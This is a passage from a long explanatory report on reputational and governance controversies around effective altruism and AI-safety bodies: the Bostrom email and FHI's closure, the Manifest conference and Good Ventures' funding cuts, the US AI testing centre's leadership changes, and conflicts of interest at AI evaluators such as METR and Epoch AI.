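Bostrom's email was offensive both for its slur and for its claim that one race was less intelligent than another. He later rejected the whole email, but critics noticed that he was much firmer about the slur, and he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in intelligence between groups. Some readers concluded that he still believed what he had written and regretted only the wording.

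His defenders thought this was unfair. They argued that if he was unsure about the science, a confident denial would have been a lie, and that a philosopher should not have to profess certainty to win forgiveness. This is a reasonable defence of his refusal to take a position on genetics, but it does not explain his claim that the email misrepresented his views even in 1996, since he had written at the time that he thought the sentence was true. He may have meant that its tone misrepresented him or that he had never really believed it, and he needed to say which.

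He could also have addressed the claim without settling any scientific question, by admitting that he had made a sweeping and insulting statement about millions of people on the strength of some reading, and that he had been wrong to do so whatever the causes of differences in test scores. And he could have cited evidence that environment has a powerful effect on scores. The forum user titotal linked to work by intelligence researchers which reported that IQ scores had risen by 18 points in 50 years, that moving from a poor family to a rich one through adoption raised scores by 12 to 18 points in one study, and that the gap between racial groups in the United States had been shrinking.

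An apology that discusses the science can also restart the argument. In the discussion below Hashim's statement, users were soon debating whether races differ genetically in intelligence, and one wrote thousands of words arguing that they do. Hashim had posted the statement partly to show that the Centre cared about inclusion, but a Black reader who followed the link would have found that debate underneath.

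### Speaking about another organisation's employee

Peter Berggren asked why the Centre had commented on what looked like a personal matter unrelated to its programmes. The user britomart, a self-described relative outsider, replied that Bostrom was so prominent that silence would have looked like approval. Another user doubted that a movement that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping people, mostly in Africa, needed to prove it was not racist. Britomart answered that people can send aid to Africa and still believe Africans are inferior.

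Britomart's reaction shows that silence has drawbacks. But an organisation that condemns one person it does not employ will find it harder to stay silent about the next, and it usually knows no more than anyone else who reads the news. The Centre also had no decision to announce. It could have said that it would not tolerate racism at its events or on its staff, a rule it could enforce, and left judgement of Bostrom to Oxford. That would have reassured britomart without the Centre speaking for thousands of people.

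The Centre was also inconsistent. In January 2023 its parent charity was still controlling what staff could say about FTX, a matter on which it faced legal risk and had much to explain. Yet the Centre condemned Bostrom, for whom it had no legal responsibility, within three days. One forum user complained that the Centre's ordinary employees needed permission to comment on controversial subjects, while Hashim seemed free to give his opinions.

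### What closed the institute

FHI's decline began before the email became public, as the dates given by Sandberg and Ough show.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A new chair takes over the philosophy faculty; several FHI staff say relations then worsened |
| 2019 | FHI staff list "administrative headwinds" among the main threats to the institute |
| 2020 | The faculty freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
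| 2021 | FHI's AI governance team leaves Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions |
| June 2022 | FHI's staff numbers have fallen back to their 2017 level |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the email |
| August 2023 | Oxford ends its investigation |
| Late 2023 | The faculty announces that it will not renew the remaining contracts |
| April 16, 2024 | Oxford closes FHI |

The freeze was especially damaging because FHI would shrink quickly if it could not recruit. Sandberg explains that researchers had contracts of two or three years, and that only about 30% received an extension. Funding did not solve the problem, and a large part of the £13.3 million grant remained unspent.

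FHI staff blamed the faculty's bureaucracy. They joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small approved grant into FHI's account. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid forecasting project there, was offered money to expand it, but the university could not easily accept a grant that would pay outside software engineers.

The faculty had grievances too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments, and Bostrom spent little time on relations with the faculty. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and wrote to Bostrom that the institute had suffered because its director put his own research first. The letter reached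 the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year. Sandberg also accepts that FHI invested too little in university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional centre in the same faculty, outlived FHI, which suggests that the rules alone did not cause FHI's closure.

In public, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and, when he asked, that the email had played no part. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted this account. Bostrom and Sandberg would naturally rather blame bureaucracy than a scandal, and a university might not admit to closing an institute over one. But the freeze came more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email cannot have caused it.

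The email is harder to rule out as a reason for the final decision, which the faculty announced within months of the investigation's end. The affair further damaged FHI's reputation, and the suspension removed the director while senior staff were trying to save the institute by hiring a chief executive, joining an Oxford college, leaving the university or moving to the physics faculty. When they asked the university for clarity, it refused to discuss the matter with anyone except the director, whom it had barred from working. Without the email, one of these plans might have succeeded, but their chances were already poor. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Ough reports that Ord called the closure "over-determined" at a farewell gathering.

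FHI is therefore a better example of governance risk than of reputational risk. Its host controlled its hiring and money, and its director neglected that relationship for years. Bostrom left Oxford in 2024 and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, according to *Nick Bostrom—CV*. The governance team, which had left in 2021, survived as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

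## Lighthaven, the Manifest conference and Good Ventures

In June 2024, two months after Oxford closed FHI, the Guardian accused Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley, California, of hosting speakers with racist or eugenicist views. Manifest had rented its venue from Lightcone Infrastructure, so Lightcone and its donors came under attack for guests they had not chosen. That month Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work. Its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, then argued publicly about how responsible donors are for what their grantees do.

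### The venue, the conference and the foundation

Lightcone runs the online forum LessWrong and rents out Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley, for events. LessWrong is the centre of the rationality community, which included many of the first people to worry about AI. Members of this community value "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from its associations and from the other opinions of the person who holds it.

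Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction market company Manifold, organised the 2024 event with Rachel Weinberg and another colleague. About 600 people came, and Lightcone made a profit on the booking.

Good Ventures belongs to Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, investigated and recommended grants, but the couple had the final say over their money. Open Philanthropy had supported Lightcone for years, though in 2023 it declined to fund anything except LessWrong.

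### The Guardian's article

Jason Wilson and Ali Winston's article appeared on June 16 under a headline that began "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties". It covered both Manifest's guests and a lawsuit in which the FTX estate was trying to recover about $5 million from Lightcone and related organisations.

According to the estate's complaint, FTX's foundation sent two payments of $500,000 in the summer of 2022 as a deposit on the hotel, and approved a $1.5 million grant to Lightcone that October. Lightcone completed the purchase a week before FTX went bankrupt. A company owned by Jaan Tallinn lent $20 million for the building and repairs. Habryka denied that any FTX money had paid for the hotel.

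The guests named in the article included Jonathan Anomaly, whose 2018 paper *Defending Eugenics* supported a "non-coercive" form of eugenics and drew protests from other academics. Anomaly says US universities have been "ideologically captured". Another guest, the political writer Richard Hanania, had called for more policing, incarceration and surveillance of Black people. A Manifest representative told the Guardian that the organisers knew some guests had controversial views, but had invited them for their expertise and not to talk about race and IQ.

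Lightcone's supporters found many mistakes in the Guardian's article. It confused Manifund, a charity, with a prediction market, and grouped people who want to speed up AI with people who want to make it safe. It also called Lighthaven a "walled, surveilled compound", but a member of the team that built the venue said it was an old inn with a fence. The Guardian corrected the article, but critics complained that Habryka's denial still didn't appear until the tenth paragraph. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024), written by an attendee, called the reporting shabby and described a conference with a mathematics lecture, a debate on AI safety and a night market.

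The mistakes damaged the article's credibility, but its main claim about the guests did not depend on them. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), written by a pseudonymous attendee, calls the article flawed but agrees with most of its description of the event. It counts eight special guests, across Manifest and a related event called LessOnline, who were associated with eugenics or with claims about racial differences in ability. It also reports that some other attendees would cautiously test whether a new acquaintance was open to such ideas.

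### How the organisers chose their guests

Chen took responsibility in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (Chen, 2024). He had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, looking for notable people who had something interesting to share and whom other attendees would enjoy hearing. He vetted people for conduct. The organisers had a short list of people they would not admit because of past behaviour, hired security guards and appointed two people to take complaints. They did not exclude anyone for their opinions.

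A couple of months before the event, the organisers discussed whether they had invited too many controversial people. Chen worried that provocative guests would drive reasonable ones away. He tried to balance the provocative guests with others who were "warm, kind and gracious", and later thought he could have done more. He found some of Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful, but had formed a better opinion of him from his longer essays and from working with him.

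This did not satisfy Peter Wildeford, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank. He stayed away because he wanted to talk about forecasting without having to "balance out" people like Hanania. He later apologised for misdescribing one of Hanania's essays, but did not change his mind about attending. A volunteer at Manifest said they would not have gone if they had known that scientific racism was an acceptable topic there.

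TracingWoodgrains, who had criticised the Nonlinear investigation, defended Hanania's invitation. He argued that Hanania had long promoted prediction markets and often challenged his right-wing readers, for instance over cruelty to animals. If Wildeford would attend only with Hanania excluded, TracingWoodgrains preferred that Wildeford not attend.

In the discussion of *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, a Black attendee said they enjoyed the event and found many of the "edgy" guests very nice. The attendee pointed out that civil rights law, which Hanania blames for some of the left's influence on institutions, is the reason they have basic rights. They thought other Black people could reasonably decide not to come.

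Participants also disagreed about what Hanania had meant. Many read one of his posts as calling Black people animals. He told a forum user that he had meant criminals and people who make excuses for them, and that he had written the post in anger, without thinking. Jeff Kaufman, who does not follow Hanania closely, suspected that he was deliberately ambiguous so that he could always fall back on an acceptable reading.

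Habryka thought it somewhat fair to criticise the organisers for their choice of speakers, but not for every person who bought a ticket to a public event. Manifest could have kept ticket sales open while being more selective about the 57 people it advertised on its website. Inviting someone gives them status, and an organiser with thousands of possible speakers loses little by passing over a few. Chen's defence is strongest for Hanania, who had a clear connection to the subject.

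Lightcone had less to do with the choice. Habryka said he would rent Lighthaven to almost anyone who paid enough, including teams at AI companies whose work he condemned more strongly than anything at Manifest. Sam Altman has also spoken at an event there, and a critic has attacked Lightcone for hosting it. Manifest's organisers had repeatedly told Lightcone that restricting who could attend would be very damaging to them.

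But Lightcone had promoted Manifest alongside its own LessOnline, as part of a series of events. When a forum user pointed out that outsiders could easily mistake Manifest for a Lightcone project, Habryka agreed that this was fair. Helping to advertise a customer's event makes it harder for a landlord to distance itself from the customer's guests.

### Good Ventures leaves several areas

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that its rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in more. It took responsibility for the decision, saying that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it and that it was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

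It did not list the areas. Readers of *An update from Good Ventures* (Alexander Berger, 2024), the EA Forum announcement by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, tried to work them out. One reader named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Berger apologised to grantees for the surprise and warned that his staff would face more limits on what they could fund.

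Lightcone lost its eligibility for grants even though it worked on AI safety, which remained one of Good Ventures' priorities. Habryka therefore thought the announcement was misleading. In his view, Good Ventures had blacklisted particular methods, associations and conclusions within areas it still supported. Moskovitz replied that he had needed "broad strokes" to remove the areas that caused problems. Habryka thanked him for the clarification and said the original announcement should have made this clearer.

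Manifest was at most one reason for the change. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton), a podcast published in May 2025, Habryka said that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. But Moskovitz had the same kind of problem as Manifest in mind. When a forum user asked whether he meant Hanania, he answered that rationalists actively make room for people with fringe opinions, even in spaces where they are guests.

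### Moskovitz's case for keeping a distance

Moskovitz argued that the public holds a donor responsible for downstream grants, whoever chose them. In 2019 he had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed him. A public clarification helped only a little.

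The Guardian's headline is further evidence for this, because it named Bankman-Fried even though the story was about the speakers. He had no part in Manifest and had been in custody for ten months when it took place. The headline named him because his exchange's money had gone to the organisation that owned the building.

Moskovitz objected when people summarised his reasons as "PR risk". He said energy, attention, capacity for stress and political influence were scarcer for him than money. He was willing to use them on work he believed in, such as his political giving, which made him anxious about retaliation. He was less willing to use them to defend insect welfare, which he was not convinced deserved money more than the welfare of chickens or pigs. He also had a moral objection to hearing that somebody he loathed had been given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform".

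Moskovitz had first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant. He said this failed because his first impressions did not predict well enough which grants he would later regret. Employers have the same difficulty with candidates, since a check that predicts poorly either misses most of the trouble or rejects many harmless people. Moskovitz chose to reject more grants and accepted that he would miss some valuable work.

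Moskovitz's moral argument is the hardest to answer, because nobody has a right to a donor's money and a donor can refuse to fund something he finds repugnant without a cost-benefit analysis. But it does not explain all the cuts. Few people find research on shrimp welfare repugnant, and Moskovitz said that he cared about digital minds and hoped someone else would fund the work. He gave up those areas because his attention was limited and, for digital minds, because he worried that the subject would make people think AI safety was about conscious, Terminator-like machines.

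The cuts were also unlikely to prevent much bad publicity. One forum user observed that most negative coverage of effective altruism over the previous year had concerned FTX and AI risk, and that Good Ventures was still funding work on AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that plenty more criticism would come but thought less exposure would reduce it. He also admitted that having separate foundations had not protected him after FTX collapsed, because outsiders saw him as sharing Bankman-Fried's worldview. Leaving a field does little to change such existing associations, though it may spare a donor the next controversy.

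### Habryka's case against it

Habryka argued that a donor who avoids association makes it harder for everyone else to know what is going on. He particularly disliked the idea of donors using intermediaries to avoid being seen to support work, which he thought destroyed trust. Moskovitz did not defend that tactic. He had once suggested creating an independent endowment to fund unusual work, but his team had told him critics would still hold him responsible.

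They disagreed more sharply over secrecy. Moskovitz said he would not explain particular decisions because each explanation gave effective altruists more to attack. Habryka thought grantees would respond to unexplained limits by avoiding anything that might fall outside them. He also believed that research on AI risk could not succeed if a funder decided in advance which conclusions people could reach.

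On the podcast, Habryka said he thought Open Philanthropy staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so nobody would propose a grant unless its reputational risk was *obviously* low. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025) warns that the episode is one-sided and says the hosts invited Open Philanthropy to respond. Habryka also had a financial interest, as the head of an organisation that had lost its eligibility.

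Even so, the public record supports much of what he said about guesswork. Forum users had to piece together the list of abandoned areas from hints, and Berger's post named only one area for other donors to take over. A potential funder of invertebrate welfare would not have learned from either announcement that it needed money. Based on Habryka's account of what staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had discouraged people more widely than he intended, and he promised to try to reduce the effect.

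Good Ventures also gained little by keeping its limits secret. It wanted to avoid an argument about them, but had one anyway with people who were partly guessing what the limits were. A short list of excluded areas, with a note that the donors did not want to defend the exclusions, would have drawn criticism but spared applicants a lot of wasted work.

There is less evidence for Habryka's wider predictions. He expected the cuts to reduce total support for this kind of work, because unusual ideas had attracted donors such as Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. AI safety funding has instead grown and come from more sources since 2024. The growth of AI is probably the main reason, so the cuts may still have done harm. He also argued that a donor who gives in to reputational pressure invites more of it, but there is little evidence either way.

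### Lightcone's finances after the cuts

Lightcone later settled with the FTX estate. It also had to replace Open Philanthropy's money, so it appealed to its users for donations. In late 2024, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (Habryka) asked for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months, citing "a shifting funding landscape".

A year later Lightcone needed about $2 million more, and Habryka warned that it would probably close and sell Lighthaven unless it raised at least $1.4 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) shows $1,457,155 in donations through that page alone. About $500,000 of the previous year's funding had gone to Lighthaven, which hosted more than 35 programmes and large events.

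Lightcone survived without its former funder, but it has unusual advantages. Thousands of people use LessWrong, many of them well paid, and Habryka can appeal to them directly. A small group studying insect welfare or digital minds has no comparable audience, so it is more vulnerable to losing a large donor.

### Coefficient Giving and other funders since 2025

Open Philanthropy responded to the cuts by looking for other donors. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes this as a major change of direction after a decade of working mainly for Good Ventures, and reports early success. Tuna and Moskovitz supported the change, and Moskovitz had offered in 2024 to leave the board if that would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

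Good Ventures had reversed part of its withdrawal a month earlier. A note added to *An update from Good Ventures* on October 1, 2025 said Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on humanity's long-term future of the kind Bostrom's institute used to do, case by case. The note did not mention Lightcone, the rationality community or animal welfare. Open Philanthropy played down the change, because it could now take promising projects to other donors whether or not Good Ventures wanted them.

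The reversal suggests that the original cuts were too broad, at least for digital minds. It also fits Moskovitz's claim that he had limited attention, since other donors could now share the work of choosing and defending grants. Either way, researchers in that area had gone more than a year without access to the field's largest funder.

In 2024 Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which he saw as a way to bring in more donors. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry if this had happened, and that he wanted more independent funders too. In 2026 Moskovitz supplied nearly half the money in the main round of SFF, which Habryka had helped to build.

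The grant that SFF withdrew in October 2026 shows that sharing a fund with another donor has not removed the problem of association. SFF has at least published some of its limits, including a rule on messages advocating violence, which applicants can check before applying. It is much harder for them to predict which other public statements will lose them a grant.

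## The US government's AI testing centre and the removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its AI testing centre, then replaced him within days, reportedly because the White House disliked his connection to Anthropic. Two years earlier, the department had appointed another researcher, Paul Christiano, even though some government scientists reportedly objected to his ties to effective altruism. Dustin Moskovitz could stop funding people whose associations troubled him because the money was his, but a government that tests AI systems has less freedom because it needs experts, and many of the best ones learned their trade at the companies it tests.

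### The centre and who chooses its head

The centre evaluates advanced AI models for safety and capabilities, and helps develop standards for such tests. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The Biden administration set the centre up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, the centre agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office.

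The new administration disliked the word "safety". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that NIST told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

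The Senate confirms the director of NIST but not the head of the centre, whom the Commerce Department selects. The White House also has a say. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that, about six months earlier, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation came around the time Burns got the job and lost it, though Reuters did not connect the two.

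### The objections to Paul Christiano

Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher whose research centre gave rise to METR, had strong technical credentials. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the institute. They feared his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise its objectivity. One source alleged that the agency had rushed through his hiring without anyone knowing. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, reportedly chose him herself.

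VentureBeat's report relied on "at least two" anonymous sources. They may have described the mood in the office accurately, but they could not show how many of their colleagues would resign. VentureBeat published the report before hearing back from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano. The Commerce Department announced Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety that April, and no mass resignation became public.

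The complaint about the hiring process deserved an answer whatever Christiano believed. Members of Congress from both parties had already criticised NIST for planning research grants for the new institute without announcing a competition. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with its own links to effective altruism. A hurried, unexplained appointment was bound to look like another decision made without open competition. The department could have answered much of the criticism by publishing the job's requirements and how it had compared candidates.

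Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, defended Christiano's appointment. Biden's executive order had asked the institute to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He also said the institute had to hire quickly to meet the order's deadlines. But he sympathised with NIST's scientists, because the agency had always done well-grounded measurement and now had to build tests for "hypothetical risks". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best people.

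Kaushik's worry about method is more useful than the worry about the effective altruism movement. Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may design tests that are likely to find danger, or read an ambiguous result as alarming. Other scientists can check for both by reviewing the tests. Knowing that the designer is an effective altruist helps them decide where to look, but they can't judge the quality of the tests from that alone.

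Christiano also had a more conventional conflict of interest, which VentureBeat's article did not mention. He was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, and he stepped down to join the government. Resigning ended that tie, but it could not have satisfied people who objected to his beliefs.

### Four days in April 2026

By the time Commerce chose Burns, a connection to Anthropic had become a political liability. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security".

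Burns is an AI safety researcher. At OpenAI he led a 2023 study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, and his most recent employer was Anthropic. The known dates run like this:

- **Around Monday, April 20.** Burns starts at the centre. This date is an estimate, based on Straight Arrow News's statement that he lasted four days.
- **Thursday, April 23.** The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reports that he is out. A Commerce spokesman names Chris Fall as the next director. Fall ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

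The Washington Post reported that the White House was concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic. The Commerce Department gave Mitchell (2026) a blander account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* reported that the department had selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

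These accounts are compatible, because the Post offered a reason and the department only described a sequence of events. The department praised Fall's "scientific leadership" but did not explain why Burns, its first choice, was removed. The word "onboarding" also suggests that Burns never quite had the job. However, the Associated Press says that the centre's director was hired and then fired within days, and The Daily Signal first wrote that Burns would leave the centre, then corrected the story. The disagreement may be mostly about wording, since new employees are often still being onboarded in their first week.

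The Post's explanation is more convincing. Burns's qualifications cannot have changed much in four days, and the administration was openly fighting with his last employer. Employers rarely look for a better candidate after the first one has started, so it is less likely, though possible, that Commerce simply found someone it liked better.

Burns's time at Anthropic would have been near the top of his CV, so nobody had to investigate him to discover it. If the White House had a veto, Commerce should have obtained its agreement before letting him start. The Future of Life Institute made a similar mistake when it promised a grant before it had finished checking the applicant, but in that case the applicant was also at fault. Burns had hidden nothing and had already left Anthropic.

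### Conflict of interest and political hostility

There was a reasonable case against appointing him. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models because of concerns about their hacking capabilities, then lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). If a recent Anthropic employee had been running the centre, many people would have discounted that verdict, even if it was correct.

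US ethics rules cover this situation. Federal employees generally may not work on matters that affect their own investments. For a year after leaving a company, they should normally also stay out of specific matters involving it if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless an ethics official gives permission. Officials who have to sell shares can often postpone the tax on the gain.

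Recusal would have been awkward for the centre's head, because the centre tests few companies and Anthropic is one of the most important. A deputy would have had to make the decisions about Anthropic for the first year, including some of the centre's biggest. Still, Commerce could have announced such an arrangement on the day it appointed Burns. In its statement to The Daily Signal, Commerce mentioned neither a conflict of interest nor any attempt to manage one.

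The objection also seems to have been about Anthropic in particular. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, whose models the centre has tested for as long as Anthropic's, though that job was older and so the conflict was weaker. A general concern about industry ties would probably have come up before he started, so a quarrel with Anthropic explains the timing better.

The White House was already softening towards Anthropic when Burns, a scientist who understood the company's technology, lost the job. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time. About a week later, Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) described an administration inching towards welcoming the company back because its models were too powerful to ignore.

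A testing centre needs people who have seen how the most capable models behave during training, which tests miss things and what a company might leave out of a report. Only a few companies build these models, so a candidate can hardly get that experience without also acquiring former colleagues, loyalties and often shares. Academics and career officials have fewer ties but usually less direct experience. Recruiting from nonprofits doesn't fully solve the problem, since critics have made the same objection to METR.

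With a fixed rule, such as a requirement to sell their shares or to have been out of a company for a year, candidates would at least know whether they were eligible. They cannot plan for an objection that depends on the president's current relations with a company. Researchers at other companies will have noticed that they could give up a well-paid job for a government post and lose the post the same week.

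The law offers them little protection. American presidents may fill political posts with their supporters. Officials may not discriminate by political party when filling career posts, but a former employer is not a party, so this rule would probably not have helped Burns in either kind of post.

### Chris Fall, Arvind Raman and the White House

Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* quotes no explanation from him, but a Commerce official said the appointment was always intended to be temporary. The department had not said this in April, when it presented him as the leader who would ensure that America led the world in evaluating AI models. If it did plan a short appointment, it removed Burns without having a long-term replacement. By Straight Arrow News's count, Fall was the third head of AI testing to leave in about a year. In October he became a vice president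 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2026).

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head of the centre. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University, and the Senate confirmed him on May 18, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026). He had been sworn in at NIST only three weeks before Fall resigned. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the Associated Press reported on November 8 that it had not done so and that the head of NIST was still doing both jobs.

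Meanwhile, the White House has become more directly involved with the centre. In October, Reuters relayed The Information's report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials then told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

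The centre has also become more secretive. In May it published details of new testing agreements with AI companies, and within days staff were ordered to take the page down. A source told Axios that staff got no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Later the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

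Some observers think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, both of which would help an organisation with a budget of only $10 million. Critics worry that officials will alter or bury findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check while the centre publishes nothing. A director with ties to Anthropic might have favoured that company, but an acting director who has two jobs, and whose staff answer informally to the White House, is poorly placed to resist political pressure on behalf of any company.

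### Former company staff at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited from the same companies and put their former employees in charge of its science. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

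The British government has treated shares as a problem to manage. In 2023 it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, to chair the taskforce that became the institute. It announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models or safety tools for them. The Civil Service Management Code requires other staff to declare any shares whose value they could increase through their official position, and then to follow their department's instructions about keeping, selling or managing them.

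The law also requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, with some exceptions. That makes it harder for a minister to reverse an appointment because of a dispute with the candidate's last employer. Security clearance is a separate check and can still exclude someone.

These rules deal better with financial interests than with personal loyalties. A researcher who has sold all their shares in a company may still have close friends there or hope to work there again, and so could go easy on it. Britain can delay or restrict the jobs that officials take after leaving government, but a rule strict enough to remove the temptation to favour a future employer would also put off many of the specialists the institute wants. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because departments do not generally publish ordinary civil servants' declarations.

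The British approach has also had an easier test, because no UK government has blacklisted a leading AI company and then had to decide whether one of the company's former researchers should judge its models.

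## METR and the independence of evaluators

Collin Burns reportedly lost a government post because he had worked for a company the government would be testing. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, faced a similar objection in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested it as an outside check on AI companies, including his own. Critics attacked the politics of METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and cited its staff's and donors' ties to Anthropic and effective altruism.

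Attacks like these matter because outsiders can rarely repeat an evaluator's work. The evaluator may be studying an unreleased model or a company's private records, so readers have to trust its account. Good methods leave less room for bias, but somebody still decides which tests to run, how hard to press the company and how to word an ambiguous finding. A person who owns shares in the company, or hopes to work there, may decide differently without noticing. Two organisations that test AI models had learned this before the campaign against METR.

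### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit that has produced widely used tests of AI models. In 2024 its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing and securing AI systems. After Gray Swan launched in July 2024, opponents of the bill accused him of promoting a law that would bring customers to his own company.

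Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their AI investments. California's governor vetoed the bill that September.

There is no good evidence that Hendrycks supported the bill for money, and he had been warning about AI for years before Gray Swan existed. But he did have a conflict of interest, because a legal duty to audit models creates work for companies that test them. Giving up the shares removed the incentive from then on, but it could not show what had motivated him earlier. Because he did it under attack, some people saw it as an admission. He would have been in a stronger position if he had given them up before his organisation sponsored the bill.

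Hendrycks's challenge to the investors was partly fair, because many of them had far more money at stake. But a smaller stake could do him more damage, because he was asking legislators to treat him as a disinterested expert, while people expect investors to argue for their investments.

### Epoch AI, OpenAI and Mechanize

Epoch AI got into trouble over a contract with OpenAI. In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned from dozens of mathematicians. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. On the same day Epoch updated its paper to disclose that OpenAI had supported the project. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was involved.

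Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. He said it had agreed not to disclose its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch was holding back a set of solutions as a check.

Later evidence partly vindicates Epoch. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%. This did not prove OpenAI had cheated, because the company had tested a different version of the model with more computing power. But the result embarrassed Epoch's funder, and a captured evaluator would have been reluctant to publish it. The damage came from Epoch's secrecy, because if it had named OpenAI in November, readers could have allowed for the connection when they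 first saw OpenAI's score, and the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part.

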